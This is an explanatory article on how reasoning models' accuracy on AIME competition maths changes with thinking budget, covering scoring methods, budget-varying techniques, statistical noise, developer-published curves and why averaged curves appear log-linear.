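# Accuracy against thinking budget for reasoning models on competition mathematics

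## What a curve of accuracy against thinking budget shows

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Language models produce text in tokens, which are word-pieces often about as long as a short word, and the tokens in the chain of thought are called thinking tokens. A model's thinking budget is the amount of thinking it does, or is allowed to do, on one problem. A few hundred thinking tokens are about the length of a brief plan, and 50,000 are about the length of a novella.

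More thinking costs more money and takes longer, so developers want to know how much it improves accuracy. They usually test this by giving a model the same contest problems at several thinking budgets and plotting the share it gets right. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included such a plot for the company's reasoning model o1, and other developers have since published their own. Two curves with the same axis labels can come from quite different experiments, and in some of those experiments the curve cannot go down as the budget grows.

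### The contest

The problems usually come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which the Mathematical Association of America runs for students who excelled in an earlier round. Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. According to Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*, each right answer earns one point, wrong answers earn nothing, and later problems are generally harder.

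Each AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a program can grade an attempt by comparing two numbers, and a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The program checks only the final answer, so a model can earn the point with faulty working. The MAA sets two exams a year, AIME I and AIME II, which evaluators usually combine into one test set of 30 problems.

### The vertical axis

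The simplest score is pass@1, the share of problems a model answers correctly with one attempt each. Evaluators often average over many attempts per problem, which gives a less noisy estimate of the same quantity.

Majority-vote accuracy is a different measure, in which the evaluator samples several answers to a problem and keeps the most frequent one. With 64 samples, the score is called cons@64. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI reported 74% for o1 with a single sample per problem, 83% with cons@64, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 samples. Voting doesn't always help. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts. If the wrong answers are spread over dozens of integers, the right one will nearly always win a vote of 64. But if 60% of the attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer will nearly always win, and the model will do worse on that problem than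 with a single attempt.

Any-correct scoring is more generous still: a problem counts as solved if any answer submitted during the run was right. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, used it for long runs in which a model could submit up to 999 answers. For tasks marked right or wrong, their score for run $i$ after $t$ tokens is

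$$S_i(t) = s_i \, \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if any submission in the run was right and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa_i$ is the token count at the first right submission. The score is 0 before that point and 1 from then on, so a model that submits the right answer and then three wrong ones keeps full credit. The average of these scores cannot fall as $t$ grows, so a curve drawn this way is not evidence that long thinking is harmless. McFadyen and colleagues also rescored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission. Solve rates were lower on most of their benchmarks, and the drop was largest on a medical benchmark where models reached a correct answer and then changed it.

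Researchers apply the same rule to separate attempts with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), one set of eight attempts at AIME 2024 by the small open model Qwen3-1.7B averaged 43.8%, while at least one of the eight was right on 76.7% of the problems. Someone who needs a single answer and has no key to check it against can expect the lower accuracy.

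### The horizontal axis

Thinking budgets can be measured in thinking tokens, compute (the number of calculations the hardware performs) or money. These measures are nearly interchangeable for one model at one price, but not across models, because a large model does more calculation per token than a small one. Some token counts also include more than thinking. The totals in McFadyen and colleagues' study, for example, combine input, output and reasoning tokens. A majority vote over 64 samples uses about 64 times the compute of one attempt, but takes hardly any longer if the samples run in parallel.

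Whatever the unit, the budget axis is usually logarithmic, so the step from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Each tenfold step is called a decade. A curve that looks straight on this axis is log-linear, meaning that accuracy rises by a fixed number of percentage points each time the budget grows by a fixed factor. The straight line can obscure how quickly the number of extra tokens needed for each gain grows. If a model gains 10 points per decade starting at 1,000 tokens, the first 10 points take 9,000 extra tokens, the next 10 take 90,000, and the 10 after that take 900,000. Some authors give gains per doubling instead. A doubling is about 0.3 of a decade, so 3 points per doubling is about the same slope as 10 points per decade.

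Converting tokens to time requires a speed, such as a round 50 tokens a second, which is close to the 52.8 that *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The price for converting tokens to money can come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists 40 dollars per million output tokens.

| Thinking tokens | Time at 50 tokens a second | Cost in dollars at 40 per million | For comparison |
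|---|---|---|---|
| 7,320 | 2.4 minutes | 0.29 | longest average budget in the s1 experiment |
| 18,000 | 6 minutes | 0.72 | typical AIME chain for two small open models |
| 36,000 | 12 minutes | 1.44 | a contestant's average time per problem |
| 180,000 | 1 hour | 7.20 | |
| 540,000 | 3 hours | 21.60 | the whole AIME sitting |

The smallest figure comes from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which forced a model to keep thinking past the point where it would have stopped. The 18,000 is roughly what Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-3-7B-Think generated per problem in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*.

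Models generate tokens at very different speeds. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a running comparison by an independent testing firm, listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 30 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra at 67 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 94 (both at maximum effort), and the specialised fast model Celeris-1 at 1,581. At those speeds, an hour of output ranges from 108,000 tokens to 5.7 million. Anthropic also offers a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. In fast mode, the same chain of thought stays at the same point on a token axis but moves left on a time axis and right on a money axis.

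### Four ways to vary the budget

Researchers commonly get points at different budgets in four ways. They can sort a model's answers by natural length, the number of thinking tokens it uses without intervention. They can change the effort setting, a control with levels such as low, medium or high that the model is trained to follow. They can impose a hard cap, a token limit at which they cut off the chain of thought and either require an answer or count the attempt as failed. Or they can use forced extension, which keeps the model thinking when it would otherwise stop, usually by inserting a word such as "Wait".

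In a hypothetical AIME counting problem, the correct answer is 232, and a solver who counts the overlap between two cases twice gets 265. With no budget imposed, a model uses about 8,000 thinking tokens and is right half the time.

Suppose a model attempts the same problem 100 times, and a researcher sorts the attempts by natural length. The short chains are mostly right because the model happened on a neat way to split the cases. The long ones are mostly wrong because the model started badly and kept trying to fix its work. Accuracy falls with length on a plot of these attempts, but length may have done no harm, since the bad start produced both the long chain and the wrong answer. The researcher can use the plot to estimate how likely a long attempt is to be right, but not what would have happened had it been shorter.

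Pooling different problems makes this worse, because hard problems tend to produce both long reasoning chains and wrong answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) avoided the pooling problem by sampling five responses per question, ranking them by length within the question, and averaging accuracy at each rank. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compares lengths within questions. In its results, length mattered mainly on questions that the model could solve some of the time. Accuracy stayed high at nearly any length on easy questions and low on the hardest. Neither method controls for whether a response happened to start well or badly.

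When the researcher raises the effort setting from low to high, the model tries its formula on a small case, finds the overlap and answers 232. This is a proper intervention, since the researcher changed the setting and the answer changed with it. But the setting changed the model's whole manner of working, not only the length. The model also still determines how much it writes. Gema and colleagues, who requested budgets through prompts and built-in effort levels, found only a modest correlation between the budget requested and the length produced, so they plotted accuracy against the average length used. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive bias in reasoning models, measures consumption for the same reason.

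With a hard cap at 4,000 tokens, the model is stopped halfway through its cases. Muennighoff and colleagues do this by appending the marker that ends the thinking stage, sometimes followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model then gives whatever answer it has. The result measures how much of the answer was ready after 4,000 tokens of a chain begun with no knowledge of the limit. A model that had known about the limit might have picked a quicker route and got 232. If the evaluator marks unfinished attempts wrong instead of forcing an answer, the left end of the curve mostly shows how many chains had finished. The wording of the cut can also matter. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models interpret words like "some" and "or", stopped Qwen3-8B at 1,024 tokens both with a bare cut and with a stop phrase that mentions limited time, and the measured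 effects differed by about 3 points.

Forced extension makes the model keep thinking after it would have finished. For example, when the model has settled on 265 after 8,000 tokens, the evaluator blocks the end marker and inserts "Wait". The model may then reread its cases and find the overlap that made 265 wrong. In a run where it had settled on 232, it may abandon the correct answer. The experiment measures the effect of thinking past the model's stopping point when prompted by a word that hints at a mistake. Muennighoff and colleagues call the combination of hard caps and forced extension "budget forcing".

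The choice of method can change the shape of the curve for a single model. Gema and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 trivial counting questions padded with five distracting numerical statements. When they sorted its responses by natural length, accuracy dropped from 70% on the shortest to 30% on the longest. The drop did not appear when they varied the requested budget instead. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two methods agree for R1-32B. Its chains of 12,000 to 16,000 tokens were right 47.3% of the time when they ran long naturally and 48.2% when they were forced to. The paper concludes that the decline at long lengths is not an artefact of forcing. That is a fair reading, but the naturally long chains may well come from harder problems, in which case the two accuracies would be similar for different reasons.

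### Noise on thirty problems

On a 30-problem test one problem is worth 3.3 points, so a single run can score 50% or 53.3% and nothing in between. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for right-or-wrong scores as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share correct and $n$ the number of problems. With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 30$ this is 0.091, or about 9 points. The usual 95% interval around a score of 50% then runs from 32% to 68%.

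Measured scores vary between runs of the same model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with AIME 2024 among the benchmarks that varied most. (Independent attempts at 30 fixed problems can't have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure probably describes the gap between the best and worst runs.) They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

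Averaging helps with only one of two kinds of luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same problem differently each time, and data noise, which comes from the exam having these 30 problems and not 30 others. With $K$ attempts per problem, the variance of the score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

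where $x$ is the model's chance of solving a given problem and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single attempt at it. Only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows. Miller works through a case in which the chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the terms 1/12 and 1/6. On 30 problems the standard error is then 9.1 points with one attempt each, 5.9 with eight and 5.4 with 64. No number of attempts brings it below 5.3.

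Published error bars often cover only the prediction noise. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) splits 128 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem into 16 batches of eight. Average accuracy across the batches was 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and the any-correct score was 56.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Every batch used the same 30 problems, so neither standard deviation includes the variation that comes from which problems are on the exam. Setting the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero doesn't help either. In Miller's example, that makes success or failure on each problem certain, and the variance between problems triples from 1/12 to 1/4. On 30 problems, the standard error is back at 9.1 points, and repeating the run no longer reduces it.

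Every point on a budget curve comes from the same 30 problems, so an easy exam raises the whole curve, and comparing neighbouring points problem by problem removes much of that effect. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang found that pairing the problems and averaging repeated attempts reduced the smallest difference a typical comparison of two models could detect from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The rise from one budget to the next can therefore be measured more precisely than the height of the curve. A different year's exam could still change both the slope and the height. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found large differences from year to year in results on AIME papers from 1983 to 2025.

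## The steady gains that developers reported

OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 included two scatter plots of the model's accuracy on the AIME. One plots pass@1 against training compute, and the other plots it against test-time compute, which is the compute a trained model uses while working on a problem. Accuracy rises steadily in both. A day later, ARC Prize, which runs a puzzle benchmark for AI, predicted in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that many more charts of accuracy against test-time compute would follow. DeepSeek, Anthropic, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI all published such charts within a year. Leading models now score close to 100% on the AIME, so the accuracies from 2024 and 2025 no longer show what the best models can do.

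### The o1 plot

The compute axis of the test-time plot is logarithmic and has no numbers, and OpenAI doesn't give token counts, running times or costs for any of the points. The plot shows that accuracy rose with compute, but readers can't tell what budget o1 needed to reach 50% or how its curve compares with another model's. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it varied the compute. It tested o1 at the "maximal test-time compute setting" unless otherwise specified, so lower settings presumably existed, but some of the points could come from hard caps on compute.

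ARC Prize interpreted the plotted points as a log-linear relationship between accuracy and compute. It also pointed out that users couldn't choose how much compute the model used, because OpenAI had fixed the amount and not disclosed it. ARC Prize argued that a single benchmark score for a model like this has no objective meaning, since the score depends on the compute allowed.

The test-time plot is easy to confuse with the training plot beside it. OpenAI later showed a similar chart for o3, the successor to o1, without explaining the horizontal axis. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that the axis most likely measures the compute used in reasoning training. The first version of o1 on that chart scored about 25% with four orders of magnitude less compute than o3. The slope of a training plot measures the gain from training a model further, not the gain a finished model would get from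 thinking longer.

### What 64 or 1,000 attempts added

OpenAI did publish figures for repeated attempts at the same problem. These are its results on the 2024 AIME, with the gain from voting converted to points per tenfold increase in attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote of 64 | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 2.3 points |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 6.7 points |
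| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 4.9 points |

GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model without long chains of thought, and o1-preview was an early version of o1. (The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o 12% and not 9.3%. The difference is less than one problem in 30.)

Making 64 attempts instead of one raises compute by 1.8 decades (factors of ten). Voting among the 64 attempts added 8.9 points to o1's accuracy, or about 5 points per decade. Using the learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 samples brought o1 to 93%, a gain of 19 points over three decades, or about 6 points per decade.

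The slope missing from the o1 plot, the one for longer chains, could be higher or lower than 5 or 6. The 64 attempts all start from scratch and none can use another's results, whereas in a longer chain a model can test its formula on a small case, find a mistake and switch to a different approach. Voting also stops raising accuracy once one answer has a clear lead on each problem. The 93% depends as well on how well the scoring function identifies correct answers, so the rise from 83% to 93% reflects both 16 times as many samples and a different way of choosing among them.

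You can't tell from a straight line on a log axis which kind of compute produced it. ARC Prize compared the o1 plot with an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write up to 2,048 candidate programs for each ARC puzzle and checked them against the puzzle's worked examples. Greenblatt's accuracy also rose log-linearly, without a long chain of thought. However, his method needs a way to check candidates, and AIME problems don't come with worked examples.

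### The log-linear formula

A log-linear curve has the equation

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b \log_{10}(\text{budget})$$

where $b$ is the number of percentage points gained per decade. The constant $a$ is the height of the line at a budget of one token, which has no practical meaning. Two points on the curve, with budgets $B_1$ and $B_2$ and accuracies $A_1$ and $A_2$, are enough to find the slope:

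$$b = \frac{A_2 - A_1}{\log_{10}(B_2 / B_1)}$$

Because only the ratio of the budgets matters here, $b$ is the same whether the budget is measured in tokens, seconds or dollars, as long as the model's speed and price stay constant. Only $a$ changes with the unit.

To gain $g$ points, a user has to multiply the budget by $10^{g/b}$. If the slope $b$ is 20 points per decade, gaining five points takes 1.8 times the budget. If it is 5, the same gain takes ten times the budget. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy can't pass 100%. A line that starts at 60% at 10,000 tokens and rises 20 points per decade reaches 100% at a million tokens.

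### Curves from four other model releases

DeepSeek (2024) announced its reasoning model R1-Lite-Preview that November with a plot of AIME scores and the comment that they improved steadily as thought length increased. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the ends of the curve as 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens and 66.7% with more than 100,000. The budget grew at least a hundredfold, so accuracy rose by an average of at most 23 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek's headline score of 52.5% corresponds to about 24,000 tokens.

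DeepSeek didn't explain how it varied the length or whether it used voting. The scores weakly suggest that it did use voting for the 66.7% result, which is exactly 20 problems out of 30. A majority vote always gives a whole number of problems, though an average over several attempts can too. The 52.5% score equals 15.75 problems, so it must be an average. If the 66.7% does come from a vote, the gain of 23 points per tenfold increase in length isn't due to longer chains alone.

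Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let developers set a thinking budget in tokens. Anthropic reported that the model's accuracy on mathematics questions rose logarithmically with the number of thinking tokens allowed, and plotted this for the 2024 AIME. The model generally stopped before using its full allowance. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* contrasts this with the developer product, which it says streams thinking tokens until they reach the requested number and then answers.

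Anthropic discussed voting and other parallel methods separately and illustrated them with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Its AIME headline scores are easier to misread. R&D World listed two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 61.3% and 80.0%. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, another DeepLearning.AI news item, reported that the 80.0% came from parallel thinking with a 64,000-token budget. The 61.3% is presumably the score without parallel thinking. Treating 80.0% as the last point on the budget curve would attribute about 19 points to longer thinking when they came from running chains in parallel.

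Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a hard cap on thinking length. At the limit, the software inserts a sentence about the user's limited time, which ends "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now." The Qwen Team had trained the models to answer with a full chain of thought and with none, and found that they could also answer from an unfinished one without being trained to do so. The report describes consistent improvement across tasks as the budget grew.

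With thinking switched off, the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 40.1% on the 2024 AIME and 24.7% on the 2025 AIME. With thinking on and a limit of 38,912 output tokens, it scored 85.7% and 81.5%. These are averages over 64 samples per problem, with no voting. On the 2024 papers, thinking raised the score by 46 to 50 points for every model from 4 billion parameters to 235 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.8% with thinking, well ahead of the largest model without it. The gain per token can't be calculated from these pairs of scores, because a model with thinking switched off still uses an unknown number of tokens to write some working in its answer.

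OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models with downloadable weights, each with three effort settings. OpenAI plotted pass@1 against the average length of the chain of thought plus the answer, and reported "log-linear returns on most tasks". On the 2024 AIME, the larger model scored 56.3% at low effort, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high. The smaller one scored 42.1%, 80.0% and 92.1%. Its chains of thought averaged more than 20,000 tokens on AIME problems.

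Three points are a weak test of a straight line. The smaller model gained 38 points from low to medium and 12 from medium to high. That fits a log-linear curve only if the first step lengthened the reasoning chains about three times as much as the second on a log scale. So a chart that spaces low, medium and high evenly will usually have a different shape from one that plots the same scores against tokens.

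Letting the models run Python code also changed the curve. On the 2025 AIME, code raised the larger model's score from 50.4% to 72.9% at low effort, but only from 92.5% to 97.9% at high effort. Going from low to high effort therefore added 25 points with code and 42 without it, so slopes measured with tools shouldn't be compared with slopes measured without them.

| Model | AIME papers | Budget range | Accuracy, low to high | How the budget varied | Voting |
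|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | year not stated | under 1,000 to over 100,000 tokens | 21% to 66.7% | not stated | not stated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2024 | no figures in the text | 61.3% headline score | token allowance, with early stopping | reported separately |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2024 | no thinking to 38,912 output tokens | 40.1% to 85.7% | thinking off or on; hard caps in between | none |
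| gpt-oss-120b, no tools | 2024 | low to high effort | 56.3% to 95.8% | effort setting | none |
| gpt-oss-20b, no tools | 2024 | low to high effort (over 20,000 tokens on average) | 42.1% to 92.1% | effort setting | none |

### Tokens allowed and tokens used

When a model uses fewer tokens than it is allowed, as Claude usually did, a curve of accuracy against tokens allowed can look quite different from one against tokens used. *Budget Internalization* (2026) gives both sets of numbers for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on contest mathematics.

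| Tokens allowed | Average tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2k | 2,000 | 0% |
| 4k | 3,990 | 1.1% |
| 8k | 7,820 | 7.8% |
| 16k | 14,170 | 38.9% |
| 32k | 21,770 | 65.6% |
| 64k | 27,320 | 78.3% |

Accuracy plotted against the token limit is flat at first, then rises steeply, then rises more slowly. Over the last three doublings of the limit, the slope falls from 103 points per tenfold increase in tokens to 89 and then 42. The plot against tokens used is close to a straight line, with slopes of 120, 143 and 130 over the same three steps. Returns seem to diminish as the limit rises largely because most chains finished before reaching the higher limits, so raising the limit from 32k to 64k added only about 5,500 tokens to the average used.

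These slopes are several times DeepSeek's slope of 23, but the steep middle of the curve probably reflects how many attempts finished within the limit. At the 2k limit, nearly every attempt hit the cap and none was correct. The steeper slopes therefore don't show that Qwen3.5-4B makes better use of extra thinking.

Training can also change the curve. *Budget Internalization* tested copies of the model trained with a fixed budget of 4k tokens. These copies averaged 35.9% at 4k, against 1.1% for the original, but only 48.2% at 64k, 30 points below the original. A developer who wants one model to do well on both short and long budgets needs to train it for both.

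### How a model learns an effort setting

Reasoning models usually learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. Raschka (2026) explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 rewards only the final answer and its format, not the chain of thought. A correct answer after 40,000 tokens therefore earns the same reward as one after 4,000, so training gives the model no incentive to be brief. To create effort settings, developers usually add something that depends on length.

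*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) collects the methods that developers have disclosed for controlling thinking effort. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow keywords such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling a continuous effort value during reinforcement learning and penalized it for every token. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3's reward when its work on a problem exceeded that problem's token budget. DeepSeek trained several specialist models with different length penalties and context windows, then trained DeepSeek-V4 to imitate them.

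A simplified version of the per-token cost shows why this works. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $T$ be the number of thinking tokens, and let $\lambda$ be the price of a token at the chosen effort setting. The model then trains on

$$\text{reward} = c - \lambda T$$

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a final check of the working takes 5,000 tokens. At low effort, with a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the check lowers the reward by 0.1, so it is worth doing only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. At high effort, with a penalty of 0.002, that threshold falls to 1 point. Training with both penalties, and with the effort setting in each prompt, teaches the model to skip the check at low effort and do it at high effort when the gain falls between the two thresholds.

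If accuracy also follows the log-linear formula, with $b$ written as a fraction, the average reward is highest at

$$T^* = \frac{b}{\lambda \ln 10}$$

If accuracy rises 20 points for each tenfold increase in tokens ($b = 0.2$), the best length is about 4,300 tokens at the low-effort penalty per token and 43,000 at the high-effort one. Cutting the penalty to a tenth makes the chain ten times as long and raises accuracy by 20 points. A developer who lowers the penalty by the same factor from each setting to the next would get points evenly spaced on a log axis of length.

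Rewards of this kind work on averages, so, as Sun and colleagues note, nothing in the training guarantees that a higher setting will do better on any particular problem. Settings with the same name also aren't equivalent across developers, since "high" may mean a small penalty per token in one model and a large token budget in another.

Anthropic's developer documentation describes adaptive thinking, in which Claude decides when and how deeply to think based on the request. Thinking is on by default in Claude 5 and later models. An accuracy curve for newer models like these has to plot the tokens actually used, because the points don't have fixed token budgets.

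### Effort settings on 2026 models

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, has three sizes with five or six effort settings each. According to Raschka, the Ultra setting on GPT-5.6 Sol uses a similar level of effort to Max but divides the work among four subagents, copies of the model running in parallel. An accuracy curve that ended at Ultra would mix serial and parallel compute, much as the headline figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

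Sun and colleagues varied effort on eight 2026 models: three sizes of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran the models on the 2026 AIME, with ten attempts at each problem at every setting, and also used GPQA and two tests in which models act as software agents. The models often solved more problems in total at higher effort, as in the older curves.

Sun and colleagues found that higher effort settings raised costs even on tasks that a model solved at every setting, in the most extreme case to 42 times the cost at the lowest setting. They concluded that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a ceiling that a model approaches only on harder problems. On an exam where most problems are easy for the model, much of the horizontal distance between two settings is therefore money spent on problems it could already solve.

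A higher total can also hide losses on individual questions. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA, it solved 16 more questions but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the total itself fell. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 when Sun and colleagues raised its effort to extra high. Such reversals were less apparent on the AIME and GPQA than on the agent tests.

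Many reversals, in which a model solves a problem at low effort but misses it at high effort, are probably luck. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving an AIME problem on each attempt, whatever the effort setting. With ten attempts at each setting, it has a 65% chance of solving the problem at least once at any one setting, and a 23% chance of solving it at low effort but never at high effort. Sun and colleagues ran one agent test four times and found reversals at rates comparable to chance, so they don't treat the reversals as evidence that more effort made the models worse at those tasks.

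They also tried a policy that starts every problem at the lowest setting and retries at the highest only if a checker rejects the first answer. On the AIME, the median saving across models was 25.3% compared with always using the highest setting, and no model solved fewer problems. The saving is the more informative result, because a policy that gets a second try with the help of an answer key should solve at least as many problems as a single try at the highest setting. Someone with a new problem and no answer key wouldn't know when to retry.

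## Why average scores can rise in a straight line on a log scale

The log-linear formula describes average accuracy over many problems. The average over 30 problems can rise in a perfectly straight line even if none of their individual curves is close to straight, so the formula does not imply that ten times the budget improves a model's accuracy by a fixed amount on any given problem.

### One threshold per problem

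Suppose a model never solves a given problem below some threshold number of tokens and always solves it once its budget reaches that threshold. The accuracy curve for each problem is then a single step from 0% to 100%. Take an exam of 30 such problems whose thresholds are evenly spaced on a log scale from 100 to 100,000 tokens, so that each threshold is about 1.26 times the one before and there are ten for each tenfold increase in tokens. At 1,000 tokens the model solves ten problems and scores 33%. It scores 67% at 10,000 tokens and 100% at 100,000. On a log scale, the average rises in a straight line, by about 33 points for each tenfold increase in budget, until it reaches 100%.

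Accuracy can also level off below 100%, which is harder to predict than the ceiling at 100%. If the model could not solve the six hardest problems at any budget, accuracy would follow the same line up to 80% at about 25,000 tokens and stay there. Measurements below 25,000 tokens would not reveal this limit, because the model fails those six problems at small budgets whether or not it could solve them with more tokens.

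Writing $\tau_i$ for the threshold of problem $i$ and $n$ for the number of problems, the accuracy at budget $B$ is the share of thresholds the budget has passed:

$$\text{accuracy}(B) = \frac{\text{number of problems with } \tau_i \le B}{n}$$

The slope at any point is the share of problems per decade whose thresholds lie there, so it depends on the exam as much as on the model. If the examiners dropped the ten easiest problems, the same model would score 0% at 1,000 tokens, 50% at 10,000 and 100% at 100,000, and its slope would rise from 33 to 50 points per decade. Lizka (2026) makes a similar point about charts of benchmark scores over time in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*. If a test has many tasks of similar difficulty, that level of difficulty takes up more of the score scale, and a jump in the score may only mean that a model has picked up one skill that many of the tasks share.

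The slope also poorly predicts how much a larger budget helps on any single problem. At 10,000 tokens, a tenfold increase in budget doesn't change accuracy on the 20 problems the model already solves, but raises it from 0% to 100% on the other ten. The 33-point gain in the average score equals the chance that a problem picked at random is one of those ten.

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for thresholds of this kind in real answers. They put mathematics questions to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 31 prompts, including "be concise" and word limits, which produced answers of very different lengths. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right with nearly every prompt that led it to write more than about 53 tokens and wrong with nearly all the others. For each question, they chose the length that best separated right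 answers from wrong ones. These cut-offs classified 90% to 97% of the answers correctly, depending on the model and the test.

Some of that success was guaranteed, because Lee and colleagues fitted each threshold to the same 31 answers it had to classify, and a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong fits a threshold perfectly. The models also date from before reasoning models became common, and their chains ran to a few hundred tokens. The results are decent evidence that a problem has a minimum length of working, but they don't show whether the step is as sharp at 20,000 tokens as it is at 50.

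### Why an S-curve looks straight in the middle

Exams don't usually have equal numbers of problems at every level of difficulty. If most thresholds cluster around a typical value, with fewer at the extremes, the average follows an S-curve. For a bell-shaped (normal) spread on the log scale, with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in decades, it is

$$\text{accuracy}(B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\log_{10} B - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

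where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares the even spread with a bell centred on about 3,200 tokens whose standard deviation is three quarters of a decade.

| Budget in tokens | Accuracy, even thresholds | Accuracy, bell-shaped thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

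Between 20% and 80%, a curve of this type stays within 1.4 points of a straight line, whatever its centre and width. That is less than half a problem on the AIME test set, so an AIME score can't show the bend. But the bend matters a great deal for extrapolation. In the bell-shaped case, a line drawn through the results at 1,000 and 10,000 tokens would predict 100% at about 32,000 tokens, where the real figure is 91%. The last few points would take far more tokens than a reader would expect from the first 75.

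### Repeated attempts

Real models don't switch from always failing to always succeeding. A model that has some chance of solving a problem will sometimes get it right early and sometimes late, and the simplest way to model this is as a series of independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

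$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 1\%$, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and nearly 100% after 1,000. A problem with $p = 0.1\%$ has almost the same curve on a log scale, shifted right by a factor of 10. Each problem therefore has a gradual threshold at around $1/p$ attempts, where the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% as the number of attempts grows 22-fold. A broad mix of easy and hard problems has thresholds all along the axis, so the average can again rise in nearly a straight line.

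The gain from extra attempts depends on the mix of easy and hard problems. Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.8% on AIME with single attempts and 76.7% when any of eight attempts could count. If it had had a 43.8% chance on every problem, eight attempts would have solved 99% of them. The model evidently solved some problems almost every time and others almost never.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what follows from such a mix. They started from a puzzle in an earlier study by Brown and colleagues, *Large Language Monkeys*, which let models make up to thousands of attempts at each problem and scored them by pass@k. Over a whole benchmark, the results fitted a power law:

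$$-\log(\text{average success rate}) \approx a k^{-b}$$

When success is near 100%, the left side is roughly the failure rate, so failures fell by a fixed factor for each tenfold increase in attempts. But on any one problem the failure rate is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of contest questions, using the Pythia family of small language models. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average across problems followed the power law.

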